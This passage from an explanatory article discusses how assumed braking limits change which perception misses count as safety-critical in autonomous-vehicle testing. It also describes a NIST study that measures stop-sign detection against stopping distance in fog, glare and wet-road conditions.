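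The tests also depend on the rule model's assumptions about other drivers. Suppose perception misses a car 85 metres ahead while both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 79.1 metres and the miss counts as harmless. If it can brake at 12 m/s², the safe distance is 97.9 metres and the same miss counts as safety-critical. Labelled data cannot settle which braking limit is right. A company that chose mild parameters to keep its cars moving would also make the tests easier for its detectors to pass, perhaps without noticing. It would be better to use stricter values for testing than for driving.

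### Stop signs in bad weather

Tests on newer detectors show why a fixed accuracy score can mislead. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates detectors by whether they recognise a stop sign while the car can still stop for it. The average confidence of five networks, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, must be high enough before the car comes within stopping distance of the sign.

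Fog and a low sun harmed sign recognition most. When objects blocked part of the view, the networks' outputs differed more from one another, and bad weather lowered performance further. The networks also did worse the farther away the sign was. They were trained on general everyday images and used only a camera, so a robotaxi with several sensors should do better.

Bad weather also increases the distance at which the network must recognise the sign. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with a one-second reaction time, the study's calculated stopping distance is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet. A network that first recognises the sign at 35 metres therefore passes the test on a dry road but fails it on a wet one, even if the rain doesn't affect its vision.
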